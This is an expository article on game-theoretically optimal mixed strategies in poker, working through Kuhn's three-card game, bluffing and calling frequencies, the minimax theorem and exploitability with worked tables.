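# Game-theoretically optimal mixed strategies in poker and their immunity to bluffing

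## Poker as a game of hidden cards

Poker is a family of card games in which players bet on who holds the best hand. Each player has some cards that the others cannot see. A player wins the money at stake either by showing the best hand at the end or by betting until everyone else gives up. Someone with poor cards may therefore bluff, which means betting in the hope that a player with better cards will drop out.

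Bluffing is a problem in probability as well as a matter of nerve and reading faces. According to Scientific American's *Professional Poker Players Know the Optimal Strategy but Don't Always Use It*, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern analysed a simplified form of poker in their 1944 book *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, a founding work of game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. They proved that their game has an optimal strategy and that bluffing is an essential part of it. In a two-player game, a player who bets, calls and folds with the optimal probabilities can announce them beforehand, and an opponent will still gain nothing on average by bluffing more, less or differently.

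### One hand, from ante to showdown

Full-size poker has too many cards and bets to follow on paper. In *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* (1950), the mathematician Harold Kuhn reduced it to two players and three cards, numbered 1, 2 and 3, where the higher card wins. One hand of his game is enough to introduce nearly all the betting terms.

Ann and Bob each put a forced payment of one chip, the ante, in the middle of the table. These chips form the pot. Pagat's *Poker Betting and Showdown* points out that without some forced payment nobody would have a reason to bet, because a player who bet into an empty pot would only get the same chips back if everyone else dropped out, and could lose them to a good hand. Ann and Bob then draw one card each. Ann has the 1 and Bob has the 2, and neither knows the other's card.

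Ann acts first. She can check, which means staying in without adding chips, or bet one chip. She bets. Bob can now call by adding a chip to match hers, or fold and give up his claim to the pot. If he calls, there is a showdown: both turn over their cards, and Bob's 2 takes a pot of four chips, two of which were Ann's. If he folds, Ann takes the pot with the worst card in the pack. She need not show it, so Bob may never find out what he folded to. The Gambling Regulatory Authority of Singapore's *No Limit Hold'em Tournament (RWS) Game Rules* (2025), which govern a popular full-size form of poker, state that the last player remaining wins the pot and "is not obligated to show his Hand".

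Ann's bet with the 1 was a bluff, meaning a bet with a hand that loses on average if the opponent calls. The same bet with the 3 would have been a value bet, one that wins more often than not when the opponent calls. Bob's 2 is a bluff-catcher, a hand that beats every bluff and loses to every value bet, so its worth depends on how often Ann bluffs.

If Ann checks, Bob may check too, which leads straight to a showdown, or he may bet, and then Ann has to call or fold. That gives five courses a hand can take. (Kuhn uses the one word "pass" for both checking and folding.)

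| Ann | Bob | Ann again | Winner | Chips won from the other player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| checks | checks | | higher card | 1 |
| checks | bets | folds | Bob | 1 |
| checks | bets | calls | higher card | 2 |
| bets | folds | | Ann | 1 |
| bets | calls | | higher card | 2 |

With six possible deals, the game has thirty possible plays. Full-size poker adds players, rounds of betting and the raise, a bet larger than the amount needed to call.

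### What the players cannot see

Chess is a game of perfect information, in which both players see the whole board and are uncertain only about what will happen next. Backgammon is too, despite its dice, because both players see every roll and every piece. Koller and Pfeffer, in *Generating and Solving Imperfect Information Games*, observe that every stage of such a game has a "right" move, at least as good as any other, so a player can settle on it and has no need to be unpredictable. Poker is a game of imperfect information. When Ann bets, Bob does not know which situation he is in, because he cannot see her cards.

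Game theory represents this hidden information with information sets. An information set contains all the situations that a player cannot tell apart when choosing. When Bob holds the 2 and faces a bet, his information set contains two situations, one where Ann has the 1 and one where she has the 3. He would like to call if she has the 1 and fold if she has the 3, but any rule he follows has to give the same instruction for both.

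Bob has six information sets, because he can hold any of three cards and may face a check or a bet with each. Ann also has six, one for each card at the start and one for each card after she has checked and Bob has bet.

### Pure, mixed and behaviour strategies

A pure strategy is a complete plan that specifies one action for every information set. Koller and Pfeffer compare it to a very explicit "how-to-play manual". In a game with three cards and one bet, Bob has six information sets with two possible actions in each, so he has 2⁶ = 64 pure strategies. Ann has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, because with each of the three cards she can bet, check and then fold to a bet, or check and then call.

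A player can randomise in two ways. Under a mixed strategy, the player picks one complete plan of play at random before the deal, with fixed probabilities, and follows it exactly. Under a behaviour strategy, the player has a separate set of probabilities for each information set and randomises at each decision.

Suppose Bob has two manuals that differ in only two entries. Under the cautious one, he folds the 2 to a bet and checks with the 1 after Ann checks. Under the bold one, he calls with the 2 and bluffs with the 1. Bob could toss a coin before the deal to choose a manual, or he could look at his card first and toss the coin only if he has the 2 facing a bet or the 1 facing a check. His calling and bluffing are correlated in the first case and independent in the second, but Ann can never profit from the difference, because Bob holds only one card per deal and the chance of each action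 with that card is the same either way.

Kuhn proved in 1953 that if a player has perfect recall, then for each of her mixed strategies there is a behaviour strategy that reaches every point of the game with the same probability, whatever the other players do. Perfect recall means, in Kuhn's words, that the rules allow each player to "remember everything she knew at previous moves and all of her choices" (quoted in Foo and Schipper, 2025, *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness*).

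*Games with Missing Information* (Strass, 2026) sets out the proof in a few lines, as a way to calculate the probability of betting at each information set. This probability is the total probability of the manuals that are consistent with the player's own earlier moves and call for a bet there, divided by the total probability of all manuals consistent with those moves. With Bob's coin, it is one half at both of the entries in question. When these fractions are multiplied along any path through the game, everything cancels except the probability that the mixed strategy gave to the path.

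Memory matters because converting a mixed strategy into an equivalent behaviour strategy requires the player's own past moves to be the same throughout an information set. In Strass's example, where they are not, a player picks left or right, forgets the choice, and then picks A or B. A mixed strategy can combine left with B two fifths of the time and right with A three fifths of the time. No behaviour strategy can do this, because the player can't make the second choice depend on the forgotten first one. Kuhn also proved the converse, that if every mixed strategy has an equivalent behaviour strategy, the game must have perfect recall.

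A poker player who remembers their own cards and bets has perfect recall, and so can use a behaviour strategy in place of a mixed one. In a game with twenty information sets and three actions at each, a mixed strategy may need a probability for each of about 3.5 billion pure strategies, while a behaviour strategy needs only sixty numbers. People also talk about poker in terms of behaviour strategies, since "bluff a third of the time with this hand" is an instruction for one information set.

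### Expected winnings, counted in two ways

Strategies that involve chance are compared by a player's expected winnings, the average number of chips won per deal. This average weights each outcome by its probability, accounting for both the cards and the players' random choices.

Bob again holds the 2 and faces a bet. Suppose Ann always bets with the 3, and with the 1 bets only if a coin toss comes up heads. She is equally likely to hold either card, so in four typical deals she bets twice with the 3 and once with the 1, which makes one bet in three a bluff. If Bob calls, he wins two chips against a bluff and loses two against the 3. If he folds, he loses his ante.

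- Call: 1/3 × (+2) + 2/3 × (−2) = −2/3
- Fold: −1

Bob should call, even though he loses on average when he does, because folding loses more.

These figures measure net winnings from before the ante, as Kuhn does. Measured this way, poker is a zero-sum game, in which whatever one player wins the other loses. The alternative is to treat the antes as already spent and count how much of the pot each player can expect to collect. Bob then gets zero if he folds, gains three chips (the two antes and Ann's bet) if he calls and wins, and loses one chip if he calls and is beaten.

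- Call: 1/3 × (+3) + 2/3 × (−1) = +1/3
- Fold: 0

Every figure has gone up by one chip, the ante, so calling is still better than folding by a third of a chip. The two players' results now add up to the two chips that were in the pot before the bet instead of zero, but no decision changes. It is easier to count shares of the pot when analyzing a single decision late in a hand, and net winnings when analyzing a whole game.

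### Why predictable players lose

Matching pennies, which has no cards, is the smallest game that shows the value of randomising. Ann and Bob each secretly turn a coin to heads or tails, then reveal it. Ann wins Bob's penny if the coins match, and Bob wins hers if they differ.

If Ann always shows heads, Bob can show tails and win every time. Even a slight bias loses her money. If she shows heads at random 60% of the time, Bob can show tails every time, win 60% of the rounds, and make a fifth of a penny per round on average. If Ann shows heads with probability p, Bob earns 2p − 1 on average by showing tails and 1 − 2p by showing heads. At p = 1/2 both are zero, so Bob breaks even on average whatever he does, even if he knows Ann's strategy.

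People find it hard to play like that. In the 1950s David Hagelbarger and Claude Shannon, at Bell Laboratories, each built a machine to play matching pennies against their colleagues. Shannon's sorted the play into eight situations, according to whether the opponent had won or lost each of the last two rounds and had switched or repeated in between. If the opponent had reacted the same way the last two times a situation came up, the machine played as if they would do so again. Otherwise it chose at random. In *On Hagelbarger’s and Shannon’s matching pennies playing machines* (2020), Breazu, Volovici and colleagues rebuilt both machines in software and added their own program, which looks for longer patterns. They report that their program usually beat human players, but they give no scores because the results varied so much from person to person.

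Their matches between machines are better documented. Hagelbarger's machine chose at random with even odds in any situation where it had just lost twice, but it still lost by about 113 rounds to 87 on average over ten matches of 200 rounds. A player that randomises only some of the time still follows a pattern the rest of the time.

A best response is a strategy that earns the most against the opponents' given strategies. In matching pennies, if Ann shows heads 60% of the time, Bob's best response is always to show tails. If she shows heads and tails equally often, all of Bob's strategies are best responses, since they all earn zero on average. A Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash, is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the others.

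The game's only equilibrium is for both players to toss fair coins. If Ann leans towards heads, Bob's only best response is to show tails every time. Ann's only best response to that is to show tails every time too, so her lean towards heads can't be part of an equilibrium. The same argument rules out any other lean by either player.

At an equilibrium, neither player has a reason to change strategy, but nothing in the definition guarantees that players will get there. Scientific American's description of equilibrium as the steady state that two players eventually reach by adapting to each other is therefore too optimistic. If Ann and Bob keep switching to a best response against the other's latest plan, they alternate between heads and tails forever.

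### What players mean by GTO

Poker players call equilibrium play "game-theoretically optimal", or GTO. They use the term loosely, both for exact equilibrium strategies and for the close approximations computed by commercial programs called solvers. The opposite of GTO play is exploitative play, which departs from equilibrium to take advantage of an opponent's habits. Scientific American illustrates the choice with rock-paper-scissors. Against someone who always throws paper, a player who picks evenly at random only breaks even, while one who always throws scissors wins every round until the opponent notices and switches to rock.

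"Optimal" therefore describes a defensive strategy, not the one that wins the most. GTO play is supposed to defend against bluffing, among other things, but it cannot stop bluffs from succeeding. If Bob ever folds the 2 to a bet, Ann will sometimes take the pot from him with the 1. If he never folds it, he pays her off every time she has the 3. Any immunity he has must therefore hold on average, over many deals. Poker is also harder than matching pennies because the cards are unequal, so there is no reason to expect even odds to be right. In what sense, then, can a strategy be immune to bluffing, and against which opponents?

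## How often to bluff and how often to call

The simplest game with bluffing has one bet and one reply. The pot holds P chips, and no more cards will come. Ann is equally likely to hold a hand that is certain to win or one that is certain to lose, and only she knows which. Bob always holds a bluff-catcher. Ann can bet b chips or check, in which case the better hand takes the pot. If she bets, Bob can call or fold.

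Ferguson and Ferguson call this kind of situation Basic Endgame in *The Endgame in Poker*. Their example is the last round of five-card stud, a form of poker in which each player has four cards face up and one face down. Ann shows 5, 6, 7 and 8, and Bob shows 2, 3 and a pair of kings. If Ann's hidden card is a 4 or a 9, she has five cards in sequence and wins whatever Bob has. With any other card she loses to the kings. Her chance of having the winning hand is well below one half here, but the reasoning is the same.

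Ann should always bet a winner, because checking it wins her P, while betting it wins her P if Bob folds and P + b if he calls. The remaining questions are how often Ann should bet a loser and how often Bob should call.

### Why no fixed plan lasts

Suppose first that neither player randomises. Ann either never bluffs or always bluffs, and Bob either always folds to a bet or always calls. With a pot of 100 and a bet of 100, Ann collects these amounts on average, and Bob collects the rest of the 100:

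| | Bob always folds | Bob always calls |
|---|---|---|
| Ann never bluffs | 50 | 100 |
| Ann always bluffs | 100 | 50 |

For example, if Ann always bluffs and Bob always calls, she wins 200 half the time (the pot plus his call) and loses her bet of 100 the other half, for an average gain of 50.

If Ann always bluffs, Bob does best to call every time, which cuts her payoff from 100 to 50. Once he always calls, bluffing only costs her money, so she stops, and her winning hands now earn an extra bet. Bob then does better to fold every time, because Ann never bluffs. But once he always folds, Ann can take every pot by bluffing, and the cycle begins again. In each of the four combinations, one player gains by switching. *A Little Game Theory*, a column in Card Player magazine, describes part of this cycle with flush draws, hands that need one more card of the right suit. A player who bets every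 missed draw wins pots for a while, until opponents catch on and call every time.

The cycle occurs whatever the size of the bet. For a pot P and a bet b, the entries are P/2 and (P + b)/2 in the top row and P and P/2 in the bottom row, so at each corner the same player wants to switch as when the bet equals the pot. The game is matching pennies with unequal stakes, so any equilibrium must be mixed.

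### Finding the probabilities by indifference

Ann will mix betting and checking with a losing hand only if both earn her the same amount, because otherwise she would drop the one that earned less. Parsons, Tingley and Zajdela (2021), in *When to Hold ’Em*, call this the principle of indifference. It reduces finding an equilibrium to solving two short equations. One gives how often Bob must call to make Ann indifferent between bluffing and checking, and the other gives how often Ann must bluff to make Bob indifferent between calling and folding.

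Let c be the probability that Bob calls. When Ann holds a loser, checking earns her nothing. Betting wins P when he folds and loses b when he calls. The two are equal when

(1 − c) × P − c × b = 0, which gives c = P/(P + b).

If Bob calls less often than this, Ann profits by bluffing with every losing hand. If he calls more often, her bluffs lose money on average and she should stop bluffing. Poker players call P/(P + b) the minimum defence frequency. Ganzfried and Chiswick (2019), in *Most Important Fundamental Rule of Poker Strategy*, report that many strong players rely on it against opponents whose strategy they don't know.

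Now let q be the share of Ann's bets that are bluffs. Folding earns Bob nothing. Calling wins him P + b against a bluff and costs him b against a winner. He is indifferent when

q × (P + b) − (1 − q) × b = 0, which gives q = b/(P + 2b).

Players know this calculation as pot odds. Bob pays b for a chance at a final pot of P + 2b, so he breaks even if he wins a fraction b/(P + 2b) of the time. In Ganzfried and Chiswick's example, an opponent bets 10 into a pot of 30, so a caller pays 10 towards a final pot of 50 and breaks even by winning one time in five.

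Ann still has to work out from q how often to bet a losing hand. Winners and losers are equally common, and she bets every winner. If she bets a loser with probability x, bluffs make up x/(1 + x) of her bets. Setting this equal to q = b/(P + 2b) gives x = b/(P + b), which is also the probability that Bob folds.

| Bet | Bluffs as a share of Ann's bets | Chance that Ann bets a loser | Chance that Bob calls | Ann's average share of the pot |
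|---|---|---|---|---|
| half the pot | 1/4 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| the pot | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| twice the pot | 2/5 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 5/6 |

When Ann bets more, Bob needs to win more often to justify a call, so she can bluff more often. She also risks more chips, so Bob can deter bluffs with fewer calls. As the bet grows, the share of Ann's bets that are bluffs rises towards one half but never reaches it. Her share of the pot also keeps rising, and Ganzfried (2022), in *Observable Perfect Equilibrium*, proves that a bettor who may choose any size up to a limit should bet the limit. This version of the game comes up again in the discussion of private cards as types.

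When winners and losers are not equally common, only Ann's strategy changes. If she holds a winner with probability w, she should bet a loser with probability w/(1 − w) × b/(P + b), which keeps the share of bluffs among her bets at b/(P + 2b). Friedman (1971), in *Optimal Bluffing Strategies in Poker*, gave both results for a player who appears to have the better hand a quarter of the time. With a pot-sized bet, that player should bluff with one loser in six, and the opponent should still call half the time.

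If w exceeds (P + b)/(P + 2b), which is two thirds for a pot-sized bet, Ann has too few losing hands to make up the required share of bluffs, even if she bets all of them. She should then bet every hand, and Bob should always fold.

### A pot of 100 and a bet of 100

When Ann is equally likely to have a winning or losing hand and the bet equals the pot, she bets every winner and half her losers, and Bob calls half the time. In eight typical deals, she bets her four winners and two of her four losers.

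| What happens | Deals in eight | Ann collects | Bob collects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann bets a winner, Bob calls | 2 | 200 | −100 |
| Ann bets a winner, Bob folds | 2 | 100 | 0 |
| Ann bets a loser, Bob calls | 1 | −100 | 200 |
| Ann bets a loser, Bob folds | 1 | 100 | 0 |
| Ann checks a loser | 2 | 0 | 100 |

Ann collects 600 over the eight deals and Bob collects 200, so the pot splits 75 to 25 on average. If each of them put in 50 at the start, Ann wins 25 chips a deal from Bob. She has the better hand only half the time, but she profits because she knows when she has it.

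Neither player can do better by switching strategies. When Bob calls half the time, Ann averages the two entries in a row of the earlier table, and both rows come to 75. When Ann bets half her losers, Bob averages the two entries in a column, and both columns leave him 25. All of Bob's 25 comes from the deals in which Ann checks, because he expects nothing when facing a bet, whether he calls or folds.

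### What the bluffs are for

Oddly, Bob's calling probability and Ann's bluffing probability each came entirely from the other player's payoffs. Ferguson and Ferguson point out that, as a result, the caller's probability does not depend on how often the bettor has a winner, as long as w stays below the limit. Facing a pot-sized bet, Bob calls half the time whether Ann has a winner one time in two or one time in ten, and only how often she bluffs changes.

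Changing a payoff makes the point more sharply. Suppose a sponsor agrees to pay Ann an extra 100 chips whenever Bob folds to one of her bluffs. One would expect her to bluff more. In equilibrium she bluffs exactly as often as before, because Bob's gains and losses from calling have not changed and she still has to keep him indifferent. Bob is the one who adjusts. He now calls two thirds of the time, since a bluff that wins 200 one time in three and loses 100 two times in three again earns her nothing. (With a sponsor paying in, the game is no longer zero-sum, but the indifference calculation is the same.)

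Ann's bluffs don't make money either. In the eight deals above, one bluff wins 100 and the other loses 100. She would still have collected 75 a deal if she had checked all four losing hands and Bob had kept calling half her bets.

Ann's extra 25 chips a deal come from her winning hands. If Bob knew that she never bluffed, he would fold to every bet, and her winning hands would earn only the pot, an average of 50 chips a deal. In the equilibrium he calls two of her four winning bets in every eight deals, which earns her another 200 chips, or 25 a deal. He is willing to call only because some of her bets are bluffs, so bluffing earns her more by getting her winning bets called.

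Calling also earns Bob nothing on average against Ann's equilibrium betting, but if he stopped calling, she could bet every losing hand and take the whole pot.

Parsons and colleagues test the value of bluffing in a dice game where the caller knows the bettor's plan, but not the roll, and responds perfectly. Each player puts in one chip and secretly rolls a die. The bettor can bet one more chip, the caller can call or fold, the higher number wins, and ties split the pot. A bettor who bets with 4, 5 and 6 loses an average of 1/36 of a chip per deal. Betting only with 5 and 6, or only with 6, breaks even, which is no better than never betting. Betting with 1, 5 and 6 wins 1/18 of a chip, although the caller knows that one bet in three is a bluff. The equilibrium plan, betting with 5 and 6 and two thirds of the time with 1, wins about 0.09 of a chip. Without bluffs, a plan the caller knows cannot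 make money in this game. The profit from bluffing does not depend on hiding how often the bettor bluffs.

### Where the formulas stop holding

Card Player's *Thoughts on Game Theory* notes that the usual calculation assumes no cards are still to come, value bets always win when called, and bluffs never do. Situations that meet all three assumptions are, according to the column, relatively rare in real play. When an assumption fails, the numbers change, but the indifference principle can still be used to find them.

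**More betting to come.** Suppose Ann can bet 100 into a pot of 100 and, if Bob calls, bet 300 into the resulting pot of 300. It follows from Ferguson and Ferguson's solution that Bob should always fold to the first bet. Ann makes the first bet with all her hands, then bets again with every winner and half her losers. In four typical deals she bets again three times, with one bluff for every two winners, so Bob can do no better than fold and lose the 100 he paid to call. In the fourth deal she gives up, and he gains 200. Calling the first bet therefore costs him 25 on average. The possibility of a second bet raises Ann's share from 75 to the whole pot, and Bob would lose money if he followed the one-bet formula and called half the time.

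When winners are rarer (fewer than four in nine, for two pot-sized bets), Bob goes back to calling each bet half the time. But Ann bluffs much more often with her first bet than in the one-bet game. If she has a winner one time in four, she makes the first bet with five in twelve of her losing hands, instead of one in six. She then makes the second bet with two fifths of those, which is one in six of all her losing hands.

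Ferguson and Ferguson also consider a bettor whose weak hand may improve. Suppose Ann's weak hand becomes a winner one time in five, her strong hand always wins, and there is no betting after this round. With a pot and bet of 100, checking the weak hand is worth 20. Bluffing with it wins 100 when Bob folds and loses 40 on average when he calls. If Bob calls with probability c, setting 100 × (1 − c) − 40 × c equal to 20 gives c = 4/7, so he has to call about 57% of the time instead of half. (The paper's printed formula for Bob's calling probability gives 3/7, but this is his folding probability. With no chance of improving, the formula reduces to b/(P + b), which the paper derives earlier as the probability of a fold.) Ann bets the weak hand 5/7 of the time, up from half, because a call now beats it less often.

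**A caller with strong hands.** Bob will usually have some hands that he is happy to call with, and these count toward the calling frequency the formula requires. Billingham (2013), in *Bluffing and exploitation*, solves a game with an ace, a king and a queen in which each player puts in £1 and only one of them may bet £1. With a pot of £2 and a bet of £1, the formula requires the caller to call two thirds of the time. He calls with a king only a third of the time, but he always calls with the ace. A bluffer with the queen is equally likely to face either card, so the caller still calls a bluff two thirds of the time.

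The formula fixes how often to call but not which hands to call with. Spears (2026) explains this in *Limit Continuous Poker* for a game in which each hand is a number between 0 and 1. Every hand that beats the bluffs and loses to the value bets is equally good for calling, so the caller can call with a weaker one instead of a stronger one and remain in equilibrium. Calling with the stronger ones is still sensible, since it does at least as well against every opponent and better against some who make mistakes.

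Bob can sometimes also infer something about Ann's cards from his own. In the stud example, if one of his hidden cards is a 4 or a 9, there is one card fewer that could complete her sequence. Ferguson and Ferguson find that, facing a pot-sized bet, he should always call when he holds one of these cards and otherwise fold 43 times in 70. When Ann has a losing hand, he still folds exactly half the time overall.

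The caller can call less often than the formula suggests when the bettor's weak hands are worth something if checked. In the dice game, the caller calls a bet with every 4, 5 and 6 and with two thirds of 3s. That is 11/18 of the time, or 61%, against the formula's 67%. Checking a 1 earns the bettor a sixth of a chip on average, because it ties with another 1. The caller can therefore let bluffs earn that much without giving the bettor a reason to bluff more.

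Ganzfried and Chiswick measured how large such departures can be. They solved 100,000 games with ten card values and a pot-sized bet, giving each player random chances of holding each value. The best single guess for how often to call was 46.6%, close to the formula's 50%. But the calling rate fell steadily as the bettor's range advantage grew. Range advantage is the chance that the bettor has the better hand, with ties counted as half. They propose a correction that players can do in their heads, which subtracts half the range advantage from the minimum defence frequency and adds a quarter, with the result capped at the original frequency. Against a pot-sized bet from someone with a range advantage of 0.8, that means calling 35% of the time.

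The correction cut the average squared error by 63% across three bet sizes. However, it is a line fitted to random games, and it is wrong in the extreme case where Bob's opponent always has the better hand. Bob would call a quarter of the time under the correction, when he should always fold.

If Bob can bet after a check, Ann may do better to check a very strong hand as a trap. Ganzfried and Chiswick give an equilibrium for ten equally likely cards in which the first player bets with the 9, bluffs half the time with the 2, and checks the 10. The ratio of bluffs to value bets is still one to two, as the formula requires for a pot-sized bet.

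All these calculations assume that both players know how likely Ann is to have a winner. In a real hand that chance depends on everything both players did in the earlier rounds, and Ferguson and Ferguson remark that it would be "truly remarkable" if Ann and Bob arrived at the same figure. Bob does not need an exact figure, because his calling probability stays the same over a wide range of values. He needs to know only whether winners are common enough that he should always fold. The estimate matters more to Ann, because her bluffing probability changes with it. If she thinks she has a winner half the time when the true figure is a third, she will bluff with half her losers instead of a quarter, and half her pot-sized bets will be bluffs.

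## What the guarantee says and why it holds

When Bob faces a bet of 100 chips into a pot of 100, he calls half the time, and he collects an average of 25 chips per deal. A poker player might call him immune to bluffing. That phrase combines three claims, which are true for different reasons.

If Bob tosses a fair coin to decide whether to call each of Ann's bets, he collects at least 25 a deal on average, whatever she does. She can bluff with every losing hand or with none, and she can change her plan after each deal in response to his play. Each toss is independent, so she learns nothing useful from his earlier calls.

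Ann's bluffs also break even against him on average, so he collects exactly 25 whether she bluffs with all her losing hands, half of them or none. This result is narrower than the floor because it applies only to her losing hands. If she checks her winning hands, he collects more than 25.

Finally, Bob can announce his calling probability without lowering his floor, because the floor already allows for the plan that hurts him most. Holzman makes this point in *Foundations of Non-Cooperative Games* about a player who tosses a coin to choose between two strategies. An opponent who knows about the coin still cannot push the player's average below its floor.

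Bob can still lose individual hands, and he calls bluffs as often as value bets because he can't tell them apart. His results also vary widely, with a standard deviation (a measure of how far single results typically lie from the average) of about 97 chips. If he folded to every bet, he would win the same average against Ann's equilibrium betting with a standard deviation of only 43, but his guaranteed minimum average would drop to 0.

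Bob could win 50 instead of 25 by always calling if Ann bluffs with every losing hand. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) describes the difference as what an equilibrium player gives up against a fixed opponent who plays badly. Kjeldsen (2001), in *John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem*, notes that critics have found the approach too defensive because it identifies the best a player can do in the worst case.

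### The minimax theorem

Suppose Ann and Bob cannot randomise, and one of them has to reveal a plan before the other chooses. Choosing second is then worth an average of 50 chips to either player. If Ann reveals her plan first, Bob can hold her to an average of 50 of the 100 chips in the pot by folding if she never bluffs and calling if she always does. If Bob reveals his first, Ann can win an average of 100 by bluffing if he always folds and betting only her winning hands if he always calls.

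Once the players can randomise, each can announce the equilibrium probabilities. Ann then collects 75 on average whoever goes first, so choosing second is no longer an advantage.

Von Neumann proved that it disappears in every game of this kind. According to Siegfried's *A Beautiful Math* (2006), the French mathematician Émile Borel had shown in the early 1920s that best strategies exist in some special cases, but doubted that anyone could prove it in general. Von Neumann presented a general proof to the Göttingen Mathematical Society in December 1926 and published it in 1928 in *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele* ("On the Theory of Parlour Games").

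His minimax theorem concerns two-player zero-sum games in which each player has a finite number of pure strategies. Every such game has a number V, the value of the game. One player has a mixed strategy that wins at least V on average against anything the other does, and the other player has a mixed strategy that loses at most V on average. If u(x, y) is Ann's expected winnings when she plays x and Bob plays y, then

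max over x of [min over y of u(x, y)] = V = min over y of [max over x of u(x, y)].

On the left, Ann commits to a strategy and Bob replies with the one that leaves her the least. On the right, Bob commits and Ann replies with the strategy that earns her the most. The left side is never larger than the right, because nobody does worse by choosing second. The hard part is showing that the two sides are equal when the players can use mixed strategies. Kjeldsen describes how von Neumann arrived at the two sides by supposing, contrary to the rules of the game, that the opponent knew the player's choice.

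In the one-bet game, the value for Ann is 75 as a share of the pot, or 25 as net winnings. Holzman explains the term "value" as what the privilege of playing is worth, and by that definition Ann should pay up to 25 chips a deal for her seat.

Two-player full-size poker meets the theorem's conditions because the pack is finite and players bet whole chips from limited stacks. The theorem is about mixed strategies, but Kuhn's result on perfect recall extends it to behaviour strategies in poker. *Beyond Outcome-Based Imperfect-Recall* (2025), a paper on simplifying large card games for computers, states the theorem for behaviour strategies.

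### Why an equilibrium strategy secures the value

An equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other. Safety is not part of that definition, but in a two-player zero-sum game it follows in a few steps.

Let x\* and y\* be an equilibrium, and let V be Ann's expected winnings when she plays x\* and Bob plays y\*.

1. Because y\* is a best response to x\*, no other strategy earns Bob more against x\*.
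2. Whatever Bob wins, Ann loses. So no other strategy leaves Ann with less than y\* does, and x\* earns her at least V against everything.
3. Because x\* is a best response to y\*, no strategy earns Ann more than V against y\*. So she has no strategy that guarantees more than V.

V is therefore the highest floor Ann can have, which makes it the value of the game, and x\* secures it. Bob can't push her below V when she plays x\*, because his equilibrium strategy y\* already holds her to her lowest result. The same argument with the players swapped shows that y\* secures Bob's highest floor. *Game Theory, Alive* (Karlin and Peres, 2015) also proves the converse, that any two strategies with the highest possible floors, one for each player, form an equilibrium.

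The proof assumes that an equilibrium exists. In the one-bet game, solving the indifference equations gave one. For other finite two-player zero-sum games, the minimax theorem guarantees one.

Many games have more than one equilibrium, but the guarantee still holds if Ann plays her half of one and Bob plays his half of another. Suppose the first is worth V₁ to Ann and the second is worth V₂. Ann's strategy gets her at least V₁, and Bob's holds her to at most V₂, so V₁ cannot be larger than V₂. Swapping the two equilibria shows that V₂ cannot be larger than V₁. All equilibria therefore have the same value, and the players do not have to agree on which one to play.

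### The worst-case curve

Each calling frequency guarantees Bob a minimum average payoff, which we can use to compare frequencies. Let Bob call with probability c. If Ann always bluffs, he collects 50c on average. If she never bluffs, he collects 50 − 50c. If she bluffs some of the time, his average falls between these two figures, and if she checks winners, it is never below the lower one. His worst case is therefore 50c when c is at most 1/2, and 50 − 50c when c is larger.

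| Bob's calling probability | Bob collects if Ann always bluffs | Bob collects if Ann never bluffs | Worst case | Shortfall from 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 25 |
| 1/4 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 1/2 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| 3/4 | 37.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 1 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 25 |

Bob's worst case, the payoff Ann can hold him to, rises linearly from 0 at c = 0 to 25 at c = 1/2, then falls linearly back to 0 at c = 1.

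Ann can hold Bob to exactly the peak of the tent because its sides slope in opposite directions. As c goes from 0 to 1, Bob's result rises by 50 if she always bluffs and falls by 50 if she never does. If she bluffs with half her losing hands, the rise and the fall cancel, and he collects 25 whatever he does.

The same reasoning proves the minimax theorem for any game in which one player has only two pure strategies. Each pure strategy of the opponent gives a straight line, and the player's worst case at each point is the lowest of these lines. If the worst case peaks in the middle, either one line is flat there, or one rises while another falls and the opponent can mix them so that the slopes cancel. If it peaks at an end, the opponent needs only one pure strategy, whose line does not rise inward from that end. When both players have many pure strategies, the lines become surfaces in many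 dimensions, and Karlin and Peres instead use a theorem from geometry that puts a flat boundary between a convex set and a point outside it.

Finding the peak is a linear programme, which means maximising a quantity subject to straight-line limits. Bob makes v as large as possible while keeping v ≤ 50c and v ≤ 50 − 50c. A bigger game needs one such limit for each of the opponent's pure strategies. Whitty solves a small betting game this way in *Von Neumann's Minimax Theorem*.

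The last column of the table shows the exploitability of each calling frequency, which is how far a strategy's guarantee falls short of the value of the game. In this game it equals 50 × |c − 1/2|, where c is the calling frequency, so if Bob calls 60% of the time instead of 50%, an opponent who knows this can win 5 more chips per deal from him. An equilibrium strategy has an exploitability of zero. Von Neumann observed in 1928 that an opponent can hold any strategy without the best possible guarantee below the value of the game, so every other strategy has an exploitability above zero.

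Published exploitability figures do not all use the same convention. *StratFormer* (2026), a paper on poker programs that adapt to their opponents, notes that the software library OpenSpiel adds the two players' figures together. If Bob calls 60% of the time and Ann bluffs with 60% of her losing hands, each has an exploitability of 5, and the combined figure is 10.

### Mistakes and costless deviations

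Exploitability measures how much a player can lose to an opponent who knows the player's strategy and exploits its errors. The same errors may lose nothing against an opponent who plays an equilibrium strategy.

| What Ann does | Ann collects if Bob calls half the time | Ann's worst case |
|---|---|---|
| bets winners, bluffs with half her losers | 75 | 75 |
| bets winners, bluffs with every loser | 75 | 50 |
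| bets winners, never bluffs | 75 | 50 |
| never bets | 50 | 50 |

The last three strategies are equally exploitable, but only the last one loses anything when Bob calls half the time. A winning hand earns Ann 150 on average when she bets and 100 when she checks, so checking it costs her 50.

Ferguson and Ferguson's *On the Borel and von Neumann Poker Models* calls a strategy a "mistake" only if the opponent has an optimal strategy that earns more than the value of the game against it. Checking a certain winner is a mistake, but bluffing too often with a losing hand is not. Bob can profit from the extra bluffs only by calling more than half the time, which lowers the average payoff he is guaranteed. If he always calls and Ann notices, she can stop bluffing and hold him to an average of 0.

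Bob, who calls half the time, gains nothing when Ann departs from equilibrium by bluffing with every losing hand. He profits only if she makes a mistake in Ferguson and Ferguson's sense. Goykhman (2018) therefore overstates the guarantee in *On self-play computation of equilibrium in poker*, writing that an equilibrium player is sure of a positive average over many rounds against anyone who departs from equilibrium.

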